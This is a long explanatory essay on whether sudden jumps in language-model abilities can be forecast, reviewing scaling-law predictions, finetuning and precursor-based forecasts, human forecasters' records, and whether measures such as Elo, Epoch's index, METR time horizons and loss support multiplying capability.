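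The evidence from language is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. They suggest that predicting the second kind depends on many separate pieces of learning, and call these tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes. A critic could reply that this lets the theory fit any curve, since it can explain a smooth one by adding more pieces. Michaud and colleagues admit that their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, and that treating learning as smooth might be simpler.

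They also warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise, and suggest training several models of each size to see whether the average loss falls smoothly. The later experiments with many seeds show that this check isn't enough, because the average can be smooth even when every model improves abruptly, so researchers have to look at each run separately. Baherwani and colleagues did this for one of the skills that Michaud and colleagues had identified, continuing a numbered list, and found that the models acquired it suddenly.

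### Which abilities are abrupt

The evidence for abruptness is strongest for abilities like copying an earlier sequence or applying one rule of grammar, which depend on a single mechanism that is useless until nearly complete. Knowledge of trivia grows gradually, probably because a model can learn one fact without the others. MMLU falls between the two, as scores stay flat at first and then rise gradually.

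A model's score on a test with many questions is more likely to rise abruptly if the questions all depend on the same ability. Every MMLU question requires the multiple-choice format, so learning that format can raise the whole score at once. Other gains are less synchronized. Even on the copying task, Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learned different examples at different times, so its average over many examples would rise more gradually than its result on any one of them.

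By the same reasoning, a model that can do every step of a cyberattack except one may become able to complete the attack as soon as it learns that step. Nobody has tested this on a dangerous ability as carefully as Baherwani and colleagues tested copying, and they say their findings may not extend to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

Two experiments would do most to settle the remaining cases. Developers could save many copies of a large model during training and score each copy on every question with a continuous measure, comparing the results with the score expected from random guessing. If the model improved on different questions at different times, its total score on a hard task would rise gradually even if each improvement was sudden. Developers could also train several models that differ only in their random seeds, at the largest size they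 can afford to repeat, and publish every result instead of the average. Both experiments should include reinforcement learning, since the evidence so far comes mostly from pretraining and from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

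## Whether an ability can be forecast before any model has it

A developer can prepare for an ability that arrives abruptly if somebody has forecast it. The easiest forecasting task is to predict a score on a test that existing models already partly pass. It is harder to predict when models will acquire a named ability that they all still lack, and hardest to predict which abilities will appear that nobody has thought to test for. Most published successes are at the easiest task, and they are weak evidence that anyone can do the other two.

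### Predicting a score that is already rising

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a scaling law to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss.

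The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α · C^(−k)

where C is compute, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the smaller models. Suppose that k is 0.1 and a small model has a typical pass rate of 5%, which makes the left side 3.0. A thousandfold increase in compute halves it to 1.5, and the typical pass rate rises to 22%.

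OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the results for the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

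These six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI's formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is infinite when a model never succeeds. The method therefore works for abilities that small models show occasionally, and the excluded problems were the ones most likely to require a new ability.

OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have wrongly predicted worse performance. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Models had been getting worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The published predictions also did not cover the American bar exam, on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in about the top tenth.

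To find out how common well-behaved curves are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a simple relationship between a model's loss x and its score y:

y = a · e^(c·x) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely followed the expected trend. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or jumped.

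Whether a clear trend appeared also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a trend seemed to be missing from one study only because its models were too similar to each other.

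Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39% figure by checking how well one type of formula fitted existing results. They did not test whether forecasts from small models came true, so the figure is not the share of abilities that people can forecast. Someone might predict an S-shaped curve with another formula, and a curve that fits every past model could still be wrong about the next one. Lourie and colleagues also present the problem as a limit of current practice, which better methods may overcome.

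Forecasts tend to work better when researchers control how the models are trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments of this kind in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in compute. But companies train their models in different ways after pretraining, and models with similar compute can have very different scores. The paper therefore estimates the score that only the best models at each level of compute exceed, instead of predicting any particular model's score.

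### Why loss doesn't determine multiple-choice scores

Researchers can forecast both a model's average loss and its loss on particular kinds of text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that predicts loss on one dataset from loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times the compute. But even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss on the correct answers to an exam, a developer would not know how many questions the model will get right.

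Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options share the remaining 0.6. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the correct one is the most probable and the model chooses it. If one wrong option gets 0.5, the model chooses that one instead. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases.

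A model can start getting a question wrong even as it assigns more probability to the correct answer. This happens if the probability of the correct option rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while that of a wrong option rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the LaMDA models.

Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team measured the size of the effect with five families of models and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute, where 1 means that the two always rise together. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, they scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. About 90% of the questions then had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided that probability by the total given to all the listed options, the proportion fell to 40%. Scoring answers only as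 right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that sudden jumps became gradual improvement under the Brier score. But the score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, so it can make a curve smoother without making it much easier to predict.

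Using more questions doesn't solve the problem either, because the errors don't cancel out. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them overtakes the correct answer. One proposal is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. These probabilities usually rise with the correct answer's, which is encouraging, but they vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether such forecasts would work.

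This explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. In HumanEval, models write programs instead of choosing from listed answers, which may be one reason why OpenAI was able to forecast performance on that test well.

### Predicting when a missing ability will appear

If every model scores at chance, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to produce one by taking small models that failed at a task and finetuning them (training them further) on examples of it. The finetuned models began to succeed at a higher loss, and therefore at an earlier stage, than models given only a few examples in their prompt. Finetuning on more examples made them succeed even earlier.

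Snell and colleagues described this with two formulas:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k · (ln D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, and B is the score it gets without the ability. E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and D is the number of finetuning examples. The other letters are constants estimated from the small models. Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 5,000 examples, 2.1 with 500 and 2.0 with 50. Continuing the pattern to the five examples in an ordinary prompt gives 1.9, the forecast for models that nobody has finetuned.

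They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, nearly all of which scored at chance, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On MMLU, the method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute as those used for fitting. The limit was 3.9 times on a set of school maths problems, and only about twice on CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgement.

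A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, a generous margin. Under the Chinchilla formula, 0.1 is roughly the difference between models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. But each of OpenAI's main GPT models used to take about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so a forecast that reaches only four times ahead in compute would cover only part of the step.

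All four tests were also retrospective, because the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues made one forecast about models that had not yet been built. Meta's LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require Meta to build such a model.

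The method could still be useful for dangerous abilities. If a small model can carry out part of a cyberattack after finetuning on a few hundred examples, that result is alarming even if the forecast for larger models is wrong. But someone has to choose the task and collect the examples. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as a cyberattack does.

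### Watching for warning signs inside a model

Developers can also look for signs during training that a model is about to learn an ability. This is more informative than forecasting from earlier models when chance determines which models of the same size learn the ability, as in the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, because earlier results then give only the probability that the next model will learn it.

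Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasting on induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated sequence. The head that supplies them with a record of previous tokens usually forms earlier, so Howe used its appearance to predict that induction heads would follow.

Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each learned to copy sequences at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. Their alarms went off in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, which is closer to noticing the change than to forecasting it.

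To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then settled on the rule before testing it on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten networks with a different design, and in nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language.

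Howe next tried to break the rule with a language in which the earlier head was useful for another purpose. The rule gave false alarms in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. These disappeared when Howe also required a slight improvement in the network's copying. A developer who watches for a precursor of hacking could get false alarms too if the precursor also helps with ordinary programming.

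The 975-step gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A proportional rule worked better than a fixed gap, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950. The rule succeeded in all five new networks used to test it.

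These were two-layer networks trained on invented languages, and copying is a single, unusually well-understood ability. Howe found the same order of events in three families of public language models. But their developers had usually trained only one model with each set of design choices, so Howe could not test whether the alarm could predict differences in timing between otherwise identical runs.

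A more serious problem for predicting new dangers is that Howe calibrated the warning on networks that had already gained the ability. Researchers knew which attention head to watch because Olsson and colleagues had studied models with working induction heads. The method can predict when another model will gain a known ability, but most worrying abilities have no known precursor.

### How well people have forecast AI

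Human forecasters can use information beyond a single curve, such as news of recent models and guesses about what companies will work on. The website AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives statistical forecasts for three of the same benchmarks in January 2026. Apollo used release dates to predict how highly users would rate new chatbots, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores.

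| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Apollo's forecast | Volunteers' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

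The volunteers did well overall, although their forecast for hacking was 20 percentage points too low. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% by the time some of them answered, so their forecast there is less impressive. Apollo's RE-Bench forecast was for models with little extra help from software and prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the best result. Apollo had also warned that its forecasts might be too low, because they were based mostly on models from before the shift to longer reasoning.

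Forecasts over a longer period look less accurate. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

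In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most other forecasters did, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on a competitive programming benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year earlier. Some of his other forecasts held up. He predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete six-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, which still looked about right in October. Most people had expected three hours, which AI reached in April.

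The largest forecasting error was about an ability that no model had at the time. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it.

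Forecasters have also misjudged more modest abilities. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about that year and counts one as already wrong. It was that AI without special training would still be unable to play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours.

Forecasters underestimated how much AI could help with biological weapons, an ability that matters for safety. The AI Digest volunteers gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. That alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but the volunteers' reasoning is stronger evidence. Many expected the rating to stay the same because they doubted that a model could devise a truly new threat, and they gave too little weight to how much it could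 help people with only basic training.

### Bias or unpredictability?

If forecasts are usually too low, forecasters can correct for this by raising them, just as a cook can add 50 grams to each reading from a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too light.

Todd's review gives this view some support, because he traced his errors to specific mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score tends to double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks far smaller. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

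The FrontierMath forecasts are further evidence that better predictions were possible. The median AI Digest volunteer predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and was almost exactly right. Months after that forecast, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The volunteers were unusually bullish about AI, though, so they might have been right partly because progress happened to be fast.

Correcting every forecast upward, however, would have worsened the volunteers' forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high. Superforecasters were among the most cautious groups in Todd's review, but they were the most optimistic about AI's own ability to forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expected AI to beat a human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting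 Research Institute announced that AI was already statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from 2024.

Underestimation hasn't been constant over time either. In a survey, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on the whole.

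The recent errors may also be less independent than they appear. Scores in mathematics and programming rose during the same 18 months, helped by the same advances in reasoning. If ten forecasts were wrong because they all missed those advances, they are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten unrelated errors would be.

No single adjustment would have corrected both forecasts, either. AI completed three-hour tasks about eight months earlier than expected, but solved a famous maths problem about 28 years early. Bias explains much of the error on benchmarks where scores were already rising, but it is a less convincing explanation for the maths breakthrough, where forecasters had no earlier successes to extrapolate from. Schmidt's correct prediction shows that somebody could imagine the breakthrough, but one success among so many forecasters might be luck.

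### Abilities that nobody has thought to test for

All these forecasts require someone to name the ability first. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task, Howe needs to know which attention head to watch, and survey researchers need to ask about a specific ability. Nobody appears to have made a checkable forecast that correctly predicted an ability no one had previously thought to test for.

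Part of the difficulty is logical, since researchers can't name an ability that nobody has thought of. The practical task is to decide before training which untested abilities deserve a test. Steinhardt attempts this with thought experiments, but a list of possibilities isn't yet a forecast. To test the method, researchers would have to record a list with probabilities before training, let other people search the finished model for new abilities, and count how many of those weren't on the list.

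OpenAI said in its GPT-4 report that it planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before training large models. These predictions would cover only abilities that someone had already named, and in 2026 Pachocki still expected others that he couldn't name.

A general alarm would avoid the need for a list. In earlier experiments on grokking, Howe tried a measure of a network's internal activity that required no labelled examples of the ability. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test that Howe had planned in advance, the measure produced false alarms and turned out to respond mostly to changes Howe had made to the training. This shows that a useless alarm can look convincing until someone tests it on networks that never gain the ability, though one failure doesn't show that a general alarm is impossible.

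Developers sometimes know about a new ability that outsiders could not have inferred from past scores. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews an outsider's attempt to forecast GPT-4 from scaling laws. The forecast's biggest limitation was that it ignored new methods and features, such as the model's ability to accept images. A scaling law fitted to scores on written tests has no term for image input. OpenAI knew about this feature in advance because it had designed GPT-4 to accept images.

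Estimating how many abilities testers have missed may be easier than naming them. Ecologists use the number of species they have caught only once to estimate how many they haven't caught. Similarly, a developer could ask many people to search a new model independently for unexpected abilities. If most of the abilities were found by only one person, there would probably be many more to find. But the searchers need a finished model, so a developer could use the result to decide whether to delay that model's release, but not to predict what the next model will be able to do.

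## Which measures of AI capability can be multiplied

Forecasters predict AI progress in numbers such as benchmark scores and time horizons. These numbers can be compared as multiples, such as "twice as high", only if they are on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Several common measures of AI use ratio scales, but the multiples apply to something much narrower than capability, such as correct answers, odds of winning, minutes or money.

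### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have a true zero, but the size of a multiple depends on whether one counts right answers or mistakes. If one model scores 90% and another 95%, the second gets about 1.06 times as many answers right and makes half as many mistakes. A hospital using a model to check prescriptions would care about the mistakes.

Ratios of multiple-choice scores are misleading because a model that can't solve any of the questions still scores above zero on average by guessing. On an exam with four options per question, a model that can solve 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 40% on average, while one that can solve 47% scores 60%. The second model's score is 1.5 times the first's, but it can solve 2.3 times as many questions.

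Scores also have a ceiling, so progress on a test has to slow as models approach 100%, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. Researchers then write a harder test, and nobody can directly compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who followed speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have guessed that reading comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. By 2018 language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

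### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

Chess ratings have no fixed ceiling, because a player can always gain points by beating stronger opponents. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating R and predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Ignoring draws, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of the predictions, so Elo ratings have no true zero, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player odds of about 3,160 to 1.

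A change of scale supplies the missing zero. If each player has a strength s = 10^(R/400), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for all kinds of paired comparisons. A player with a strength of zero would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. If A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, A should beat B at odds of 2 to 1, B should beat C at 3 to 1, and A should beat C at 6 to 1.

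Having A play C would test the last of these predictions, so the results could refute the model. For example, no set of strengths would fit if A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A. Michell wanted psychologists to offer a refutable hypothesis like this before they claimed to measure anything.

Bradley-Terry strengths are on a ratio scale, but only for the odds of winning a particular kind of contest. Someone who wins two games out of three has twice the opponent's strength in single games. If the same two people play best-of-seven matches, the stronger one wins 83% of them, so the ratio of their strengths rises to 4.8 even though neither player's skill has changed. Luck also affects the ratio, since a weak backgammon player can win with good dice, while chess has no dice.

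Even in games, where being good mostly means winning, win rate can be a misleading measure of skill. The best chess programs essentially never lose to a human, so by win rate their strength relative to ours would be almost infinite. But part of the reason they don't lose is that they avoid clear mistakes, which is only one part of playing well.

Some public leaderboards rate chatbots in the same way, by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. A chatbot with twice another's strength wins two out of three votes against it, perhaps because its answers are more accurate or because they are friendlier.

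Strength can also be measured by treating each benchmark question as an opponent. A model that scores 90% has odds of 9 to 1 against a typical question, and one that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1, so the second is 2.1 times as strong, though it answered only 1.06 times as many questions correctly. Most useful work outside games and exams isn't a contest. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming races has 999 times its strength, but it may be only a few seconds faster each time.

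### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index. Ho and colleagues explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both, much as a chess federation can compare players who have never played each other.

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

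score = logistic(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

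Suppose that a is 1. A model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%, so they are three units apart on the index. That distance is calculated from the logistic curve rather than observed. Other S-shaped curves would give different distances, as the table shows for two that statisticians also use.

| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap as a multiple of the first |
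|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the logistic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The models rank in the same order under all three curves, but depending on the curve, the later improvement is either a little larger than the earlier one or nearly three times as large. The index is an interval scale only if the logistic curve is the right one.

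The formula is closely related to Elo's, but its slope a differs between benchmarks. One more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. No single multiple therefore describes how much better the model has become, even at passing benchmarks. If every benchmark had the same slope, the factor would be the same on all of them, and someone could turn the index into Bradley-Terry strengths.

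The zero point on Epoch AI's capability scale is set by convention. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5, just as a person with an IQ of 110 is not 10% cleverer than average.

Another difficulty is that researchers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change as the models improve. If scores on new benchmarks rise quickly, the models may have improved a lot, or the benchmarks may be unusually sensitive to small improvements. The index can separate these explanations only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results support little more than a ranking, which matters for the dispute over whether progress sped up in 2024.

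The index shows a regular trend, which is useful to forecasters whatever the units mean. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation used no information about dates or compute. Epoch AI put the average gain among leading models at about 0.6 units a year on the original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The choice of curve also makes little difference to the broad picture. Models' scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks. This is more reassuring about which models are better than about the pace of progress, because a company could make the ranks climb faster by splitting one large improvement into ten small releases.

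### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with much more natural units. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. Its original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. As Second Thoughts describes, one set had 66 short steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and another gave human experts up to eight hours to make progress on a research problem.

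METR then fits a curve of the same kind as Epoch AI's:

P(success) = logistic(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, α is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the length of task on which the AI model has a 50% chance of success. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with h as the AI model's strength and t as the strength of its opponent, the task. An AI model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

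A time horizon can double because it is measured in minutes, which have a true zero, but capability doesn't necessarily double with it. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute increase would represent a larger gain in capability than all earlier progress in AI combined, including the invention of the computer, the first neural networks, and every language model up to Opus 4.5.

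Hardly anyone believes this about one new version of a model. Counting doublings gives a more plausible picture. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The horizon doubled about nine times between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5, and another 1.3 times between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because it had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and too few harder ones were left to show its limits. Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would have gained only seven minutes over its predecessor's estimate. The size of the gain also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, Opus 4.6 added only about 40% as much as all earlier progress. But the problem doesn't depend on one noisy result, because whenever a horizon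 doubles, the latest doubling adds as many minutes as all earlier progress combined.

One explanation is that the time people need to solve a problem grows much faster than its difficulty. Someone who finds a problem slightly too hard may need several times as long to solve it. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, a model whose ability improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's results fit this description. Each time the horizon doubles, a model completes about six percentage points more of METR's tasks, so a model that completes 70% has roughly ten times the horizon of one that completes 50%. Few people would conclude from those scores that the first model is ten times as capable.

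A task's length also depends on whom METR times. Its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired on tasks from METR's own software. If the hired people had taken twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would have doubled and the ratios between horizons would have stayed the same. Those ratios would have changed if the hired people had been slower only on long tasks.

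There is a good argument for taking the minutes literally. Employers pay for most work by the hour, and a manager who can hand over an eight-hour job saves a day, however we define "capability". On this view, a task that takes twice as long is worth twice as much, regardless of our intuitions about ability. Human hearing gives some support to the idea that intuition can mislead here, since a sound with ten times the power doesn't seem ten times as loud.

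The defence works for a single task but not for a whole job. Suppose tasks under an hour fill 70% of an office's working day and tasks of one to two hours fill another 10%. Doubling a model's horizon from one hour to two then increases the share of work within its range from 70% to 80%. Even that is optimistic, because a model fails half the tasks that are as long as its horizon. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while Lee observes that real work often involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether a job was done well.

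### Money and productivity

Money seems to avoid these problems because it directly measures what people care about. Revenue, prices and wages all have a true zero, so we can say that a company earning £20 million from an AI product earns twice as much as one earning £10 million, without having to define intelligence.

However, a price measures what something is worth to buyers in a particular market. If a rival releases an equally good model and the price of the first one halves, the first model hasn't become half as capable. Wages have the same limitation, since translators' pay would probably collapse if every office could use a flawless translation program for a few pence, even though the translators would be as good as before. A small advantage can also raise the price greatly. For example, a trading firm might pay a hundred times as much for a model that is right slightly more often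 than its competitors' models.

Productivity, the amount people produce in an hour, looks like a compromise between money and ability. It also has a ratio scale, but researchers must decide what counts as output. In July, METR (2026) listed several estimates of how much AI increases the productivity of people who build AI. Workers estimated that AI roughly doubled their productivity in METR's research and roughly quadrupled it in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, though both organizations urged caution. Anthropic also found that it was merging eight times as many lines of code into its software. Lines of code are easy to count, but the count can rise without any gain in productivity, because programmers can use more lines to do the same work.

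These figures do not track the time horizon either. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them down by roughly 20% to finding that it sped them up by roughly 20%, with many caveats. Some of the difference may come from how long people take to change their habits. Economic effects can arrive well after the ability that causes them, so economic measures give poor early warning. Their advantage is that they measure something that matters in its own right. A government knows why it should care if unemployment doubles, but not if a capability index reaches 300.

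### Loss as a shared yardstick

Loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions, also has units with a physical meaning. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, and a token to which the model gave a probability of p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store, which is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for one eighth. Better predictions therefore make smaller files. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76, the loss of the model that began to solve open mathematical problems.

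So the later model literally needs a sixth less space to store the same text. Zero loss would mean perfect prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki suggests that AI companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

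Pachocki argues for using loss partly because benchmarks go out of date quickly. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being informative by GPT-4, and giving GPT-2 a modern test would make little sense. Loss has remained useful throughout, and he thinks it will stay informative even if AI takes over much of the work of developing AI. He also argues that because new abilities mostly come from better prediction, a fall in loss can be an early sign of abilities nobody is testing for. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

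OpenAI's essay admits four weaknesses in the proposal. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including the large gains from written reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

Because the minimum loss is unknown, nobody can say what fraction of the avoidable error a model has removed. A drop in loss from 0.90 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equal reductions in loss do not mean equal gains in capability, so loss isn't even an interval scale of capability.

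Comparing models from different companies is an easier problem to solve. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each need six bits to store the word "unbelievable", but one treats it as three tokens and the other as one, their losses on that word are two bits and six bits per token. Dividing by the number of letters instead gives half a bit per letter for both. In thezvi's account of the responses to OpenAI, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman proposes a similar measure, bits per byte. Microsoft had also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private code, using the same division into tokens, and obtained a loss of 0.819. The companies can therefore compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's model, as long as OpenAI is willing to share its test.

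#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper set out early scaling laws for loss, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) gives Anthropic's own loss figures and responds to Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

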